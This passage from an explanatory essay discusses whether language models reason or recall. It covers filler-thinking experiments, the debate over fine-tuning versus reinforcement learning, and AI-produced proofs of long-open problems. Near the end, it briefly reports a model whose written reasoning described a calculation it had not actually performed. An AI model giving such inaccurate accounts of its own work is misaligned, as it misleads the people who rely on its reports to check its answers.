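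In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps, using models in which it can be switched on and off. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original's length. Accuracy was still higher than without thinking, rising from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the improvement didn't come only from switching the model into its thinking mode.

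The filler was the same for every question, so it could not carry an intermediate result from one pass to the next. It gave the network more positions to work at in parallel, but no more layers to use in succession. By the fixed-depth argument, repeating "Let me think." should therefore not replace writing down where the ball is after each swap. Filler did help with recall, but on the first set of questions the benefit grew only until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, declined from about 4,000 onward, and never matched the benefit of real reasoning.

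Most of the remaining benefit came from recalling related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted a short list of facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the list before the question with thinking switched off. This restored most of the improvement. For the question about Oasis, a model might first write that the band formed in Manchester in 1991. The name of the club doesn't follow from this, but texts that mention the band's origins are more likely to mention its first gig. The list may work for the same reason as Calderon and colleagues' article text, by recreating the context in which the model learned the fact.

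Given these results, a fall in accuracy when a model's reasoning is removed is weaker evidence that the reasoning derived the answer, because it may only have helped the model to remember. Changing one intermediate result is a better test. If a model calculates 4 × 20 = 80 and then doubles it, changing the 80 to 90 should change the answer to 180. Changing 1991 to 1992 in the notes about Oasis should not predictably lead to a different club. It might still cause a mistake, because Gekhman and colleagues found that false facts in the reasoning made wrong answers more likely.

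### Does fine-tuning memorise and reinforcement learning generalise?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce sample solutions, while reinforcement learning rewards the model's own solutions when they reach the right answer. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, concluded that the first method tends to memorise while the second learns rules that carry over to new cases. ("SFT" and "RL" are the usual abbreviations for the two methods.)

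One of their tasks was a card game in which the model has to make 24 from four cards, using each exactly once. In training, a jack, queen or king counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt said so. With a king, an 8 and two 3s, the old rule allows 10 + 8 + 3 + 3 = 24. Under the new rule that sum comes to 27, but (13 − 8 + 3) × 3 works. The other task was to follow directions through a city. The model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Chu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on text and image versions of both tasks, with these results under the changed rules:

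| Task | Before the training compared | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation figures are for individual steps, not whole routes.

Chu and colleagues define memorisation as the ability to produce near-exact copies of training examples, but their test measures whether a model can adapt to a changed rule. Before fine-tuning, the model chose relative directions well in the text version of the navigation task, but afterwards it almost never did. Stored routes alone would not explain this loss. More likely, the model had learned to answer with compass directions whatever the prompt said. It could have learned a sound method for compass directions and applied it where it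 did not fit, like the models in Chen and colleagues' study that kept to the ordinary rules of arithmetic.

After reinforcement learning, the model still solved only 15% of the card games under the new rule. Chu and colleagues also had to fine-tune it on examples before the reinforcement learning, so that its answers had a stable format.

In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast with a different task. They showed models a short program with a hidden number r, told them what it had returned for one input, and asked what it would have returned for another. Suppose the program returns r − x if x is at most 15. For larger x, it returns x + r if r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. If it returned 4 for x = 1, r must be 5, so for x = 20 it would have returned 100. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's written solutions improved results on programs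 like those in training, but lowered accuracy on other kinds, such as programs with loops. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new programs to between 1.5 and 2 times its original level, and also helped with word problems that had a hidden quantity.

Later studies attribute much of the difference to the training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) points to unchanging instructions in the training prompts. If every prompt says that a king counts as 10, a model can ignore the rule and still get every example right. Varying the instructions removed this shortcut, and adding written reasoning helped models with harder problems. With both changes, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning. The lack of written reasoning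 cannot be the whole explanation, since Vashishtha and colleagues included it in their training data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning has an advantage but tries to close the gap by filtering the examples used for fine-tuning.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked whether the usual comparison of reinforcement learning with fine-tuning gives both methods the same amount of data. During reinforcement learning, their model wrote eight solutions to each mathematics problem, whereas fine-tuning normally uses one correct solution per problem. They trained models on mathematics and tested them on 12 tasks in other areas. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning on one solution per problem did worse. Fine-tuning did nearly as well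 as reinforcement learning when they matched the number of correct solutions, about 39,000, and about as well when they also added about 98,000 solutions with wrong answers to match the total number of solutions. It did better still with a suitable mixture of sources.

Hou and colleagues found that models trained on larger datasets, which contained more of the rare solution methods, used these methods more often and solved more questions with them. This resembles Feldman's argument about rare kinds of photograph, except that here the rare item is a method that can help with many problems.

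However, 90% of the solutions in the best mixture came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that copying solutions need not prevent generalisation, but it does not show that fine-tuning could have done as well without solutions from reinforcement learning. Some of the scores may also be poor measures of reasoning. On one exam, where most questions have ten options, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7% and one fine-tuned model scored 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the fine-tuned model probably often failed to give its answer in the required format.

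As in the tests with altered problems, a model trained by either method could succeed with heuristics that happen to cover the new cases.

### Proofs that nobody had written

The proofs of open problems that AI systems produced in 2026 are unusually good evidence that a model can work out an answer rather than recall it, because the training data could not have contained the answers.

One of these problems concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the first row is a, b and the second is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13 × 13 table, each has more than six billion terms. The determinant has a shortcut, in which the number of additions and multiplications grows only as a power of the table's size. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, which is known as VP ≠ VNP.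 Anthropic released a proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another later that day. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The two proofs use similar techniques but reach different lower bounds on the number of operations, so neither is simply a copy of the other. Anthropic credits the discovery to an internal research version of Claude in its repository, which is quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

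This argument works only if nobody had already solved the problem. In 2025, an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but according to AIChief, the model had only found solutions already in the literature. A list of open problems can be out of date, especially for problems that few people work on. A proof of VP ≠ VNP is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, because specialists had treated the problem as central for more than four decades.

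Lance Fortnow describes the structure of Anthropic's proof in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The proof uses a variant of a theory by Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases. One case relies on an argument about the rank of matrices, and the other on diagonalisation, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson calls diagonalisation "the oldest trick in the book". A model could have read about all of these techniques in training, much as Ruis and colleagues' models had read documents that explain how to calculate a slope, but it could not have read how to combine them to prove this result.

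The ideas a model recalls can already be close to the result. In May 2026, a model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model, not designed for mathematics or for this problem. But in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood said that very similar ideas were already in the literature and that the proof had not credited them.

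The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October 2026, seems to depend less on familiar ideas. It implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, it is very hard to compute even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, says that the proof introduces a completely new code (a mathematical scheme for representing information), which she contrasts with two known codes. Her comments were a first reaction to a paper she found very hard to read, but she is well placed to recognise a borrowed construction.

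Using known techniques is hardly a sign of mere recall, since mathematicians do it all the time. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, jokes that AI merely combines known ideas while most mathematicians come up with new ones. He also mentions barrier results, which prove that a particular kind of technique cannot settle a given problem. These could help to judge how much of a proof is new. If a barrier rules out a familiar technique, any proof must use something else as well, though that could also come from the literature.

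A proof also differs from most written reasoning because its steps are the answer. Claude's 0.8 was misleading because the text described a calculation Claude had not done. But if Lean accepts every step of a proof, the theorem follows from those steps no matter how the model came to write them. The model may have tried many familiar approaches and kept the ones that worked. By Nwadike and colleagues' definition, such a search could count as reasoning even if the model recalled every technique it tried.

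Published proofs don't show how often a model succeeds. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents a selection of results. To calculate a success rate, researchers would also need to know which problems the models tried and failed to solve.
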